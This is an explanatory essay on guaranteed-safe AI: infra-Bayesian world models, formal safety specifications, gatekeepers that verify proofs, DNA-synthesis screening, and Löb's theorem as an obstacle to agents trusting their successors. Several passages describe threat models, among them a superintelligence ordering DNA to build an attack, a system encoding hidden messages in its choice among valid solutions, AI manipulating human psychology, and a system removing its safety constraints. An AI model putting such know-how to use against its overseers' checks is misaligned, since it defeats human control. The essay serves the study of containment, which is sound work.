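Imagine a controller with a sensor that gives a warning half the time, according to both of its models. In model A the warning is genuine. Running on after it costs 10, and nothing goes wrong if there is no warning. In model B the warning is a false alarm, so running on costs nothing, but damage worth 20 occurs when no warning comes. Shutting down after a warning costs 6 in either model. Before the sensor reports, the expected costs are:

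| Plan if a warning comes | Cost in model A | Cost in model B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Shut down | 3 | 13 | 13 |

The controller therefore plans to keep running. If it considers only what can still happen once the warning comes, running on could bring a loss of 10 and shutting down brings a loss of 6, so it abandons its plan, even though it made the plan for exactly this event. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this reversal by still counting the losses that the controller would have faced if no warning had come, so running on remains the better choice.

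A safety engineer might well prefer the controller that shuts down. But if a verifier has proved a whole policy safe, a controller that recalculates halfway may depart from that policy, and the proof would no longer cover what it does. A verifier that checks one fixed policy in advance can calculate the worst case once, and may need little more than an ordinary credal set. How much of Kosoy's theory Dalrymple needed depends on whether the system keeps revising its beliefs after deployment.

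The theory also allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might put a limit on a power grid's demand at night and not cover the daytime. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to both. An infra-Bayesian agent could learn to rely on low demand at night even if none of its hypotheses correctly describes the daytime. This partly addresses the problem that the true environment may be missing from the agent's hypotheses, because the agent needs only a hypothesis that is correct about the part of the world it describes.

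### The difficulties Kolly and Segerie reported

Kolly and Segerie thanked Kosoy for comments on their explanation, which Dalrymple proofread. In it, AI systems would draft the world model from the scientific literature, and people would check it line by line. They picture the model as a cross between Google Earth and two video games.

Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, so it was unclear how anyone would train an AI system in one or whether a computer could run one fast enough. The plan also needed a mathematical language that could combine very different kinds of model, such as random differential equations and processes that move in discrete steps. They thought researchers should work on these two problems before going far into the rest of the plan, since both can be studied separately.

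They also worried that the experts who would have to check the model might not understand its formalism. A biologist might know the facts about a virus and still be unable to tell whether an infra-Bayesian formula expressed them correctly. Kolly and Segerie report that Kosoy claimed only three people in the world fully understood the infra-Bayesian sequence, the series of posts that set out the theory. The remark is second-hand, though a student of hers also reported it, and a reader who could think of Kosoy and Diffractor asked the student who the third was.

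The remark is about one demanding series of posts, not the whole theory. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* now carries a note advising newcomers to start elsewhere, partly because its notation is obsolete. Not every expert would need the whole theory either. An engineer can judge whether 0.5% to 3% is a reasonable range for a failure rate without following the proofs about how agents revise such ranges. Somebody would still have to confirm that the software handles the ranges correctly, and in 2023 very few people could have done so. Kolly and Segerie took some hope from AlgebraicJulia, a software project that tries to make equally abstract mathematics usable by non-mathematicians.

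Dalrymple expected the world model to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A commenter on the post found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the collider. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple, writing as davidad, called the plan more of a research agenda than an engineering one and gave it about a 30% chance of working in time. Kolly and Segerie also quote Nate Soares of MIRI, who was sceptical of the technical hopes but credited Dalrymple with "a plan that is maybe feasible if they do work out".

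### The infra-Bayesian Super Mario

An early project on Dalrymple's roadmap was a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", which researchers were to build in 2023 before applying the same methods to electricity grids. About two years after the explanation appeared, one of its two authors reviewed progress and found that nobody had built the toy. He argued that if it was simple, somebody should have finished it by then, and if it wasn't, people ought to know. The lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" research to policymakers.

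In the comments, a former student of Kosoy's who had studied the theory under her for half a year asked what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario was supposed to mean. The student had "no idea" and said Kosoy couldn't guess either. The student became very sceptical of the plan because "the only part of the plan I know something about seems to be nonsense".

Another commenter guessed that the phrase meant a trial of the gatekeeper scheme inside a video game, and later added that an ARIA funding call had asked for such a trial. This does not explain what would make the game infra-Bayesian. Kolly and Segerie's definitions suggest one possibility, though nobody in the exchange proposed it. In an ordinary game, pressing "jump" leads to a fixed result or to results with known probabilities. In an infra-Bayesian game, it could lead to a set of probability distributions over results, and a player would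 have to find moves that are safe under all of them.

If that is what Dalrymple had in mind, the idea makes sense and a small version should be feasible. The criticism still matters, because two people who knew the theory well could not recognise the proposed application. In 2023, the plan's use of infra-Bayesianism was not good evidence that Kosoy, the theory's creator, endorsed the plan. Kosoy is not known to have published an assessment of Safeguarded AI as a whole.

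### Kosoy's own route

In Dalrymple's plan, people write and check the set of models, and the proof is about a policy inside those models. Kosoy's research agenda instead uses the theory to seek theorems about the learning agent. These would show that the agent comes to perform well in any world that satisfies one of its hypotheses, without anyone having to write down the correct one in advance.

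Learning theorists measure such performance by *regret*, the gap between what an agent could have achieved and what it did achieve. For an infra-Bayesian hypothesis H, let V be the best average score per step that any policy could guarantee if H were true. After T steps, the regret is

T × V − (the agent's total expected score in the worst case that H allows)

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero, and the agent eventually does about as well as H allows. In a discussion of a 2023 post, Kosoy described infra-Bayesian learning as a standard for algorithms to meet, not an algorithm itself. She said that algorithms with reasonably good bounds existed for some natural classes of hypotheses. For a more general class, in which the agent cannot observe the full state of its environment, nobody had yet proposed such an algorithm, though she thought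 one very likely existed.

Such a theorem would not replace the proof that Dalrymple wants. A bound on long-run regret allows an agent to make mistakes while it learns, and theorists often assume that the environment contains no traps, which are actions that cause irreversible damage. On an electricity grid, a learner might have to cause blackouts to find out which commands are dangerous. A gatekeeper has to stop the first dangerous command, so its model must already include that danger.

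Kosoy's approach also depends on real AI systems resembling the idealised agents in her theorems. One of her students questioned this in 2023, in a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism written after a three-and-a-half-month fellowship. The student compared a future AI system to Napoleon, who pursued goals and sometimes changed his mind but only loosely resembled an ideal reasoner. The student argued that understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian decisions would hardly have helped the British generals predict his movements. The student expected the first AI systems able to defeat humanity to be a patchwork of rules of thumb, too far from any ideal for the theory to help.

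Kosoy replied that neural networks seem inscrutable because people don't yet understand them, not because they are inherently inscrutable. Any algorithm with low regret comes close to ideal Bayesian behaviour in the long run, and she thought it very likely that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have low regret for some natural choice of starting beliefs. She conceded that finding those beliefs would be hard, but said theorists had made considerable progress with networks of two or three layers. Her argument makes it plausible that transformers approach ideal Bayesian behaviour in the long run, but it does not settle the student's worry about how close a system would be when it first became dangerous.

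The Napoleon objection mostly doesn't apply to Dalrymple's use of the theory. He needs infra-Bayesian mathematics to represent what the modellers don't know, so the AI system behind the gatekeeper doesn't have to reason in an infra-Bayesian way. For the same reason, a breakthrough in Kosoy's theory of agents would not show that anyone's model of a grid or a virus was accurate.

### Her conditions for building on a theory

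In 2026 Kosoy explained, for herself and her research group CORAL, what she would want before anyone relied on *computational superimitation* to build a superintelligent AI system. Computational superimitation is an approach from her own agenda to *ambitious alignment*, which means making a highly capable AI system's own goals safe instead of containing the system. She was answering another writer, who had remarked that very few people understood the approach's assumptions well enough to question them, and who hoped that she and Diffractor would not decide on their own that it was ready.

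Kosoy hopes that people will build superintelligence on this approach or a descendant of it, but only once the theory is "much, much more developed". She wants researchers to reduce its assumptions to a simple, intuitive core, work out in detail what they imply, and connect them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. She also wants researchers to test the theory in practice by building scaled-down systems and examining their inner workings with tools derived from it. Her last condition is that waiting for stronger evidence must be infeasible because other projects are about to produce unaligned superintelligence and refuse to coordinate on a pause.

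These conditions are about her own approach, and she did not apply them to guaranteed-safe AI. They would not carry over unchanged, since a gatekeeper is supposed to work without anyone trusting the AI system's goals. But a world model also rests on assumptions that a proof cannot check. The model Kolly and Segerie described would have had trouble meeting her demand for a simple core, because it was to contain a large part of human science. A model of a single battery and its grid would come much closer to meeting it.

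Kosoy said that she would support a global moratorium that also bound her own group. Without one, she would not commit to waiting for an academic consensus, which she expects never to come.

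## Whether safety can be stated as a formal property

Even if engineers had a perfect model of the electricity grid and everyone it serves, they would still have to define harm in terms of the model's variables. Dalrymple's sample specification limits the chance that somebody "comes to harm" because of the grid's controller, but a verifier can only check formulas about those variables. Electrocution obviously counts as harm. A cold flat may also harm an elderly tenant, but the engineers would have to decide at what temperature and after how many hours. If they forget about cold flats, a controller that saves gas by letting the heating fail in winter may pass verification with a valid proof.

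Even a perfect proof helps only if the property it proves amounts to safety, and nobody knows how to state that property formally for a powerful AI system. A grid controller can do only a few kinds of thing, so engineers can try to list the harms. A system that writes software, designs molecules and talks to people can do harm in far more ways, including some that the engineers never considered. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls this objection the "intent-specification gap".

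### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said

Yudkowsky and Soares are not known to have raised this objection to guaranteed-safe AI in this form. The online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, which they answer "No." Their argument is about the gap between a model and the world, not the difficulty of writing a specification. They add that a proof would probably not be worth it even if people could get one, and that they approve of society taking justified risks.

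Yudkowsky had already written in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a revised edition of an essay he first published in June 2022, that he would accept a powerful AI system that carried out some decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He said he was not asking for "'provable' alignment". Dalrymple's sample specification allows less than a one in ten thousand chance of harming anybody. Yudkowsky thus asks for far less assurance than the defenders of guaranteed-safe AI hope to give, and he doubts that anybody is on course to provide even that.

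A reference article on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, comes closer to the specification objection. In it, a character called Alice proposes an AI system that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety would depend on its builders' ability to give it a stable goal of doing nothing else, which is "difficult to formalize". Bob is worried about a goal inside the system. A gatekeeper checks the effects of outputs, whatever the goal, but "do nothing except answer questions" is hard to define for a gatekeeper too, because an answer changes what people do next.

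*Relevant limited AI*, another reference article on the site, describes a system with an even narrower task. It searches for formal proofs of given theorems. A simple program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only whether the proof was valid. Such a system might be safe, but according to the article, nobody has stated a plan for saving the world with a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable. A passage quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* describes an imaginary world where that ability would be enough, because aliens have promised to hand over a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. In the real world, people who want to use proofs for safety need a theorem about the world that is worth proving. Dalrymple's plan is an attempt to supply such theorems, so it depends heavily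 on the specification.

### What the sentence has to rule out

The most ambitious specification would cover everything people value. Yudkowsky thinks this is far out of reach for a first attempt, and wrote in the MIRI essay that human values are too complicated to program by hand, or even to teach to an AI system on the first try. Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI are not attempting this. Kolly and Segerie explain that Dalrymple's requirements are mostly prohibitions because "we just want to avoid a catastrophe, not solve the full value problem". Ammann would usually specify which states a system may not enter instead of describing human preferences as a whole. Showing that human values cannot be formalised would therefore not be enough to refute Dalrymple or Ammann.

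Yudkowsky and Dalrymple both take safety to mean avoiding catastrophe. Part of this is easy to state formally. If the model has a variable for whether each person is alive, "at least seven billion people are alive next year" is a short formula. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to define safety in terms of what a webcam shows, because some deadly worlds would produce the right pictures. Dalrymple's specifications avoid this problem because they describe the people in the model rather than pictures of them, but the model then has to be right about the people. The formula would also hold if those seven billion people were imprisoned or sedated. Ruling out each such outcome takes another clause, and it is hard to know when the list is complete. Ammann cites Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and critic from outside agent foundations, who thinks that nobody can prove safety in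 an open world because the proof would need a perfect account of what its authors don't know.

Ammann mostly means narrower engineering limits, such as a maximum load on a power line. Tegmark combines such limits with the broader aim of preventing catastrophes. In a talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, he said he wanted certain catastrophes, such as a hacked nuclear launch or a designer pandemic, to be impossible "according to the laws of physics". Tegmark and Omohundro hold that an AI system's computations are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions, so they would put the limits on the machines that carry out those actions. Such limits may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. A DNA synthesiser that rejects dangerous orders blocks one route to a pandemic, but a virus could still escape from a laboratory freezer.

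A commenter on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asked how anyone would specify that a program will never set off a bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet through a series of innocent-looking requests. A rule against affecting anything at all would be enough, but it would make the program useless. A programmer could instead let the program contact only certain servers, with certain kinds of message. That rule is easy to state and check, but it rules out much of what people use the internet for, and it protects the permitted servers only if the permitted messages are harmless.

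### A short list of prohibitions

Dalrymple's answer to the objection is the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerned with what is required or forbidden). As Kolly and Segerie explain it, people can find a modest list of requirements that is enough to keep an AI system from doing anything catastrophic. Dalrymple is optimistic that such a list could ensure safety for a few weeks, until somebody discovers a better solution. If D₁ to Dₙ are the requirements and T is the end of the period, the hypothesis is that some list satisfies

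D₁ and D₂ and … and Dₙ ⇒ no catastrophe before T

The list may forbid many harmless things, as long as it permits nothing catastrophic. Dalrymple's example is that somebody who knows little about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. This limit does not distinguish a symphony from traffic, and it rules out a few loud seconds that would do no damage, but any music below it is safe to hear.

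The example works because loud sound damages hearing through a single quantity that people can measure. Some antibiotics also damage hearing. The decibel limit is enough for an AI system that controls only a loudspeaker, but a system that also manages the listener's medicines needs another rule, and one that runs a large part of the economy needs a great many. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for systems that can act in few ways, though Dalrymple first proposed it for a system with enormous influence.

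Some of the obvious rules are also hard to formulate. Kolly and Segerie give the example of not increasing people's probability of dying. Taken literally, this forbids almost everything, since even sending out an ambulance slightly raises the risk to pedestrians. The rule could allow an increase of one in a million for each person, but across eight billion people that would permit 8,000 expected deaths. Dalrymple suggested defining most harms as violations of an agent's boundary, or "Markov blanket". This would cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

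Kolly and Segerie expect the requirements to conflict most of the time, so the people affected would have to bargain over them. They list countries, religions, companies and future generations among the possible parties, but do not settle who would take part or how much weight each would have.

A time limit shortens the list but creates a loophole. If the rules cover only deaths before T, a system could release a slow poison in the first week that kills people five years later. The list therefore also needs a condition on the state the system leaves the world in. Ammann offers one that works for a power grid, which is that the backup controller must still be able to restore safety. She thinks this is easier to verify than safety as a whole. Engineers can define a grid's safe states, for instance as those in which every line carries less than its rated load. For society, somebody would have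 to define what counts as recovery, and that brings back much of the original problem. Kolly and Segerie have a related worry about Dalrymple's plan, in which the system was to carry out a "pivotal process", a large intervention to end the period of greatest danger from AI. They thought it could be risky to rely on a partial list for the decades this would take.

A useful specification needs goals as well as prohibitions. Yudkowsky remarks in the MIRI essay that a sponge is very safe too. Ammann suggests treating a task as a *reach-avoid problem*, in which a policy must bring the system into a set of goal states without ever entering a set of forbidden ones. A sponge avoids the forbidden states but never reaches the goal. For a power grid, engineers can specify both, because "supply meets demand" is as easy to express as a limit on load.

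Yudkowsky doubts that this extends to a task large enough to protect the world from other people's AI systems. He argues that a plan for such a task would use facts people don't know, so they could not work out all its consequences. He was writing about people who inspect an AI system's outputs, whereas a verifier might follow chains of consequences that no person could. But people still have to write or approve the specification, and they are unlikely to include a rule against a danger they have no concept of.

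### Ordering DNA

Yudkowsky's own example of an attack by a superintelligence begins with DNA. The system emails sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix them. A safe synthesis machine could block the first step, provided that every firm used one. Dickson, Ammann and Omohundro each had a different idea of what the machine's proof would have to establish:

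| What the verifier has to prove | What it needs a model of | Harm that could still get through | Useful work it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sequence will harm nobody (Dickson) | Human biology, and what people will do with the sequence | None, if the authors define harm correctly | None in principle |
| No protein it codes for can help a virus into a human cell (Ammann) | Proteins and cell membranes | Sequences that somebody inserts into cells directly | Some gene therapies |
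| The sequence is on an approved list (Omohundro) | The machine and its list | Anything the board approved by mistake | Every new sequence until the board approves it |

Ammann would recover some of the useful work by allowing certain risky sequences. Scientists would flag every fragment that could help something enter a human cell and look for an antibody against it. The machines would refuse only the flagged fragments for which no antibody could be found. Monitoring stations would watch the environment for the flagged fragments that were allowed, and hospitals would be able to make the antibodies on site. This rule is more permissive than a ban on everything that can enter a cell, but it keeps people safe only if the stations detect an outbreak early and the hospitals can make enough antibodies in time. A proof of safety would therefore have to cover public health as well as proteins.

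Omohundro's list would exclude some useful sequences. A sequence of 200 bases can take 4²⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹²⁰, and no list could hold more than a tiny fraction of them. Nearly all the rest would be useless, but a laboratory that wants to make a vaccine against a new virus will need sequences that are not on the list, and it will have to wait for the biosafety board to approve them.

The list could also fail even if the machine worked correctly. A customer might order approved fragments from several firms and join them into something dangerous. Every order would satisfy the specification, so the board would have to consider combinations as well as single sequences. Leaving that judgement to biologists seems reasonable for DNA, because they can take their time and correct the list when they find a mistake. The machine also makes a physical product and has only one narrow way of releasing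 it.

### Influence on human minds

No one could write a useful list of sentences that are safe for an AI system to say to people. Ammann intends guaranteed-safe AI partly for systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A commenter who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis strongly expected the approach to fail for such systems, and asked her to sketch a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that would stop an AI system from exploiting it. The commenter also asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach would cover if the real proposal was to use these systems only where people could prove a solution correct and unique.

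A sound model of psychology would have to allow every reaction a person might have to a text. Nobody knows the limits of what words can make people do, so the only clearly sound model allows any reaction to any text, and a verifier that used it would have to reject every text.

Ammann's general answer, from elsewhere in her post, is to restrict how much an output can convey. Her requirement of a provably unique solution, meant to prevent hidden messages, leaves at most one bit. Where that is too strict, she would put an upper limit on the *entropy* of the choice, a measure of how much information it can carry. If k solutions satisfy the specification, choosing one of them can convey up to

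log₂ k bits

Suppose a bridge design has 200 bolts, each of which could equally well face left or right. The choice among the 2²⁰⁰ acceptable designs can carry 200 bits, enough for a hidden message of 25 characters. If the engineers fix the direction of every bolt beforehand, they prevent such a message without weakening the bridge.

Another commenter used this idea to answer the challenge about psychology. The model assumes that people are safe from any manipulation of fewer than N bits, and people use the system at most N times, at one bit each. This is a very crude model of the mind, but it could be sound if N were low enough. The commenter admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. The value would also depend on time, since a thousand hostile bits in a minute are more dangerous than a thousand in a year. Drugs and diseases also affect the mind, so the physical effects of an output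 would need a separate check. English carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a page of advice would use up a couple of thousand bits.

Limiting the number of bits in an AI system's message restricts which messages it can choose, but not what effects they have. One bit is enough to do great harm if the question is whether to launch a missile. The only correct answer to a bad question may also be harmful. If somebody asks for the most effective cigarette advertisement under 50 words, proving that only one advertisement qualifies does not make it safe to publish. People would still need a specification for which questions to ask.

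Yudkowsky's views give the approach some support. In the MIRI essay, he accepts that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at a game as simple as tic-tac-toe, but expects it to win in a domain that people understand as poorly as their own minds. A yes-or-no answer to a fixed question is much closer to tic-tac-toe than a conversation is. He still concludes that confinement can work only for a relatively weak AI system.

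Ammann largely agrees with her challenger about conversation, because a formal specification of safety for natural language looks intractable to her. She doesn't estimate what fraction of valuable work remains if conversation is excluded, but she argues that many narrow applications could together cover a lot of it.

### The price of a narrow specification

A narrow specification is much easier to prove things about, because it can use quantities that engineers already measure, and the world model needs only the variables that affect them. But the proof then covers fewer routes to harm. Suppose an AI system could cause a disaster by three routes, each with a 1% chance, and a proof reduces two of them to 0.01%. The total falls from about 3% to a little over 1%. If the system is trying to cause the disaster, the remaining risk is higher, because it can put all its effort into the third route.

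The trade-off is therefore good for a controller that only sends commands to a battery, but much less attractive for a system that can act in many ways. One reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explanation asked how the plan would handle household robots, or software that people run on their own computers. The reviewer found even a provably safe robot factory implausible, and thought AI systems would have to do at least that much to be useful.

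Ammann replies that most approaches to AI safety have a gap between what people intend and what they specify, and that guaranteed-safe AI at least makes the specification explicit, so different people can audit it. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model on written principles. Anyone can read the principles, but it is not entirely clear how they affect the model's behaviour. With a gatekeeper, the verifier checks the same formula that people read.

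People can also improve a specification that is written as an explicit formula. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to search it for surprising consequences, and Kolly and Segerie describe language models that would look for extreme situations in which every requirement is met but people are still unhappy. Rival companies or governments could check compliance with a shared limit, such as one on the computing power used in a training run, without trusting one another.

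Ammann accepts that auditing does not close the gap by itself. Readers usually spot a bad rule more easily than a missing one, and a specification long enough to cover most harms may be too long for anyone to read carefully. Auditing is more promising for a narrow system. A tenants' association reading a grid controller's specification could well notice that it had no rule about cold flats and ask the engineers to add one before winter.

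## Reflection and self-trust: a problem solved, avoided or postponed

Tenants can correct a grid controller's specification because they judge it from outside, using their own common sense. When an AI system designs its own successor and accepts only what it can prove, no one is judging from outside, and logic limits what the system can prove about proofs like its own. Guaranteed-safe AI also relies on proofs, so its proponents may have solved this problem, found a design that avoids it, or left it for later.

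### An agent that acts only on proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of agents very like themselves. For example, such an agent might run an electricity grid and send a command b only after it has proved Safe(b), the statement that b is safe. If it could hand the grid over to a faster successor with the same axioms, goal and rule about proofs, it ought to agree, since it already accepts the rule. A design "tiles" if its agents would agree, because the pattern then repeats from one agent to the next like tiles across a floor.

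The agent cannot predict every command of a faster successor, so it has to reason in general terms about how the successor decides. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, call this the Vingean Principle and credit it to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. On the grid, the reasoning would go as follows:

1. The successor sends b only if it has a proof of Safe(b).
2. Whatever has a proof is true.
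3. Every command the successor sends is therefore safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line is a problem because the successor uses the agent's own axioms, so the agent would have to prove that everything it can itself prove is true.

In an early online debate about MIRI's work, a sceptic suggested that a program could simply require a proof of safety for each change it proposed to itself. A defender answered that MIRI had started from that same strategy, but an obstacle appears when someone tries to carry it out.

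### Why a system cannot vouch for all its own proofs

Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □φ for "T has a proof of φ". A computer can store a proof as a number, so □φ is itself a statement of arithmetic, and T can be used to reason about it. The logician Martin Löb published this theorem in 1955:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means "if φ has a proof in T, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this formula only when it can already prove φ, even though the formula seems harmless for every φ.

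The argument uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "If T has a proof of this sentence, then φ." Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ.

1. Suppose that ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → φ has one too, because that is what ψ means.
2. Anyone can check a proof of ψ mechanically, so □ψ also has a proof.
3. Together these give a proof of φ. All of this reasoning can take place inside T, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
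4. T proves □φ → φ by assumption, and therefore also □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is just ψ, so T proves ψ.
6. T therefore proves □ψ as well, and from step 4 it proves φ.

Let φ be the statement 0 = 1. If T included the principle "whatever T proves is true" for every statement, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1, and therefore anything. So no consistent system of this kind can include the principle for every statement.

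Let b be a command to the grid that cuts power to a hospital. To approve its successor by the general argument, the agent has to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for b, as for every other command. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can prove Safe(b) outright. The Löbian obstacle is that the agent can therefore approve the successor this way only if it can already prove every possible command safe, in which case nobody would need to check commands.

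The obstacle arises only when an agent gives blanket approval to proofs it has not yet seen. Once T has proved a particular φ, it can trivially prove □φ → φ, so an agent can use any proof it has found and checked.

Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the difficulty. Andrew Critch published a version of the theorem in 2019 for searches with a length limit k, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates it. Suppose T proves, for every k above some point, that φ[k] is true if it has a proof within the limit k. Then φ[k] has such a proof for every large enough k. With one fixed limit, a system could in principle check every candidate proof and find that none proves a false statement. But there are about 10³⁰ candidate proofs of just 100 binary symbols, and the general argument was supposed to make that search unnecessary.

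The same theorem has a constructive use. Take two programs that face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each program cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will, and defects otherwise. If they can search long enough proofs, both cooperate, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. This is because the statement that both cooperate is true if it has a short proof, so by the bounded theorem it has one, and both programs find it.

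### Three successors, each weaker than the last

An agent can avoid the obstacle by approving only successors that use a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with an added principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁, and T₃ extends T₂, in the same way. None of these systems includes such a principle about its own proofs, and if the axioms of T₀ are true, so are those of the others.

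| Agent | System it uses | Systems whose proofs it can vouch for | Generations that can still follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | T₃ | T₂, T₁, T₀ | 3 |
| First successor | T₂ | T₁, T₀ | 2 |
| Second successor | T₁ | T₀ | 1 |
| Third successor | T₀ | None of the four | 0 |

The original agent can prove that its successor sends only safe commands, because T₃ contains the principle that T₂'s proofs are reliable. This approval also covers the successor's decision to build a T₁ agent, since that decision also needs a proof in T₂.

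The builders have to fix the number of generations at the start, which is a problem for anyone who wants AI systems to improve themselves indefinitely. For a hundred successors, they would have to start with T₁₀₀. Each generation can also prove less than the one before. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem T₀ cannot prove its own consistency. The third successor might search for proofs a thousand times faster than the original and still be unable to approve a safe command whose proof needs the stronger axioms.

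### Partial answers from probability

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be very confident in its successor's conclusions without claiming that they are all true. Armstrong did not show that any particular probabilistic agent would approve its successors. In the same year, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

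MIRI researchers later developed reflective oracles, which let an agent hold hypotheses about other agents like itself. These oracles require a kind of computation that can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. Demski wrote in 2024 that it is easy to trust somebody when you can foresee everything they will do. An agent with a reflective oracle can foresee what its successor will do, so its trust in that successor doesn't meet the Vingean Principle.

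*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is closer to a real machine's situation. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it would know the trillionth digit of π without calculating it. The usual justification for the theory is that anyone with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. If you give a 60% chance both to a statement and to its negation, you will pay £1.20 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays £1. But someone who has calculated more than you have can always take your money, and that doesn't make you irrational. Logical induction therefore requires only that nobody can exploit the reasoner *easily*, where ease depends on both how complicated the betting strategy is to describe and how much computation it takes.

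Demski and colleagues say that a reasoner of this kind has many of the properties that self-trust needs, including some for reasoning about its own beliefs. But its early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to think. It also assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at any moment, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be longer than any statement on the list. It therefore assigns no probability to a full description of its own beliefs, which is a difficulty for a theory of how it should regard its later self.

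Their own paper sketches some positive results for *updateless decision theory*. An agent that follows this theory chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. The most informative theorem shows that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it knows that its later choices will follow this rule but doesn't know what they will be.

But it needs strong assumptions. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one observation and may not lead to further modifications. The agent's estimate of the value of its later choice must also be at least as high as it would be if the agent had worked out that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They hope to replace these results with more realistic ones, though they expect those to be "still woefully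 unrealistic".

The more often an agent changes itself, the more confidence it needs in each change. The defender in the early debate about MIRI's work imagined a mind that makes a billion modifications. If each has a one in a million chance of corrupting its values, it should expect a thousand corruptions. The defender knew of no way other than formal proof for a person to be confident enough in most of those changes. Reasoning with probabilities thus removes the logical contradiction, but an agent that changes itself often still has to meet a very high standard of confidence.

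Opinion in the field has still shifted. Demski said in 2024 that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about probabilities seemed strong enough and led to less suspicious-looking solutions. He also said he was the only person he knew of who had worked on tiling and still did. The original obstacle is therefore no longer the main difficulty even for him, though nobody has a realistic theory.

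### The charge that guaranteed-safe AI avoids the problem

A critic from agent foundations could argue that guaranteed-safe AI makes no progress on the hardest part of the self-trust problem. Researchers in the field studied self-trust because a highly capable AI system may change itself or build successors, and people's safety then depends on what it passes on. Guaranteed-safe AI puts such a system behind a gatekeeper but leaves open whether the system, or anything it would build, deserves trust. This argument is a reconstruction, since no agent-foundations researcher is known to have published it.

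Demski came closest to judging guaranteed-safe AI on self-trust, although he did not mention it and was comparing methods within his own field. Explaining why he lost interest in the Löbian approach, he wrote that trying to prove a safety condition for all actions "seems like a worse paradigm" than proving safety properties of the whole system, including that those properties survive self-modification. A gatekeeper that demands a proof for every command resembles the approach he was rejecting. Dalrymple's main design certifies a whole controller before deployment, which is closer to what Demski prefers, but the proof does not cover controllers that rewrite themselves.

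Demski also wrote that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, "we are effectively in a fight with it". Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI might accept this description, because they want a barrier that holds even against a system that would remove it.

Their reply to the charge of sidestepping the problem also has to be inferred from the design. The Löbian obstacle arises for an agent that approves successors, and the basic scheme contains no such agent. The AI system behind the gatekeeper only proposes outputs. The verifier checks a finished proof about a single output or controller, and never has to prove that all its future proofs will be true. Trust in the verifier comes from people, who read its few hundred lines of code and accept its axioms.

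Unlike the embedded agents that Demski and Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency* (2019), the verifier does not have to evaluate its own reasoning.

Ammann wrote in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach is "not trying to be a solution for ambitious (intent) alignment or agent foundations". She described it as a high-security way to contain a powerful AI system and still get useful information out of it, without trying to change the system's goals. She was not speaking for all the co-authors of the position paper.

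"Sidestepping" therefore fairly describes what Ammann intends. It is a weakness only if the problem of self-trust reappears within the scheme, or if people will need an answer to it for AI systems more capable than those she wants to contain. She does not claim to have that answer. Dalrymple has since turned to questions about the character of AI systems. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* introduces him as until recently the director of ARIA's programme. It presents his move towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, as part of a path to coalitions of aligned AI systems.

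### A stronger theory can certify the checker

The people who build a gatekeeper can support their trust in its logic with a proof in a stronger system. If the checker accepts proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, they can use set theory, the usual foundation of modern mathematics, to prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true of the whole numbers. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the proof shows the soundness of a weaker system, not of set theory itself.

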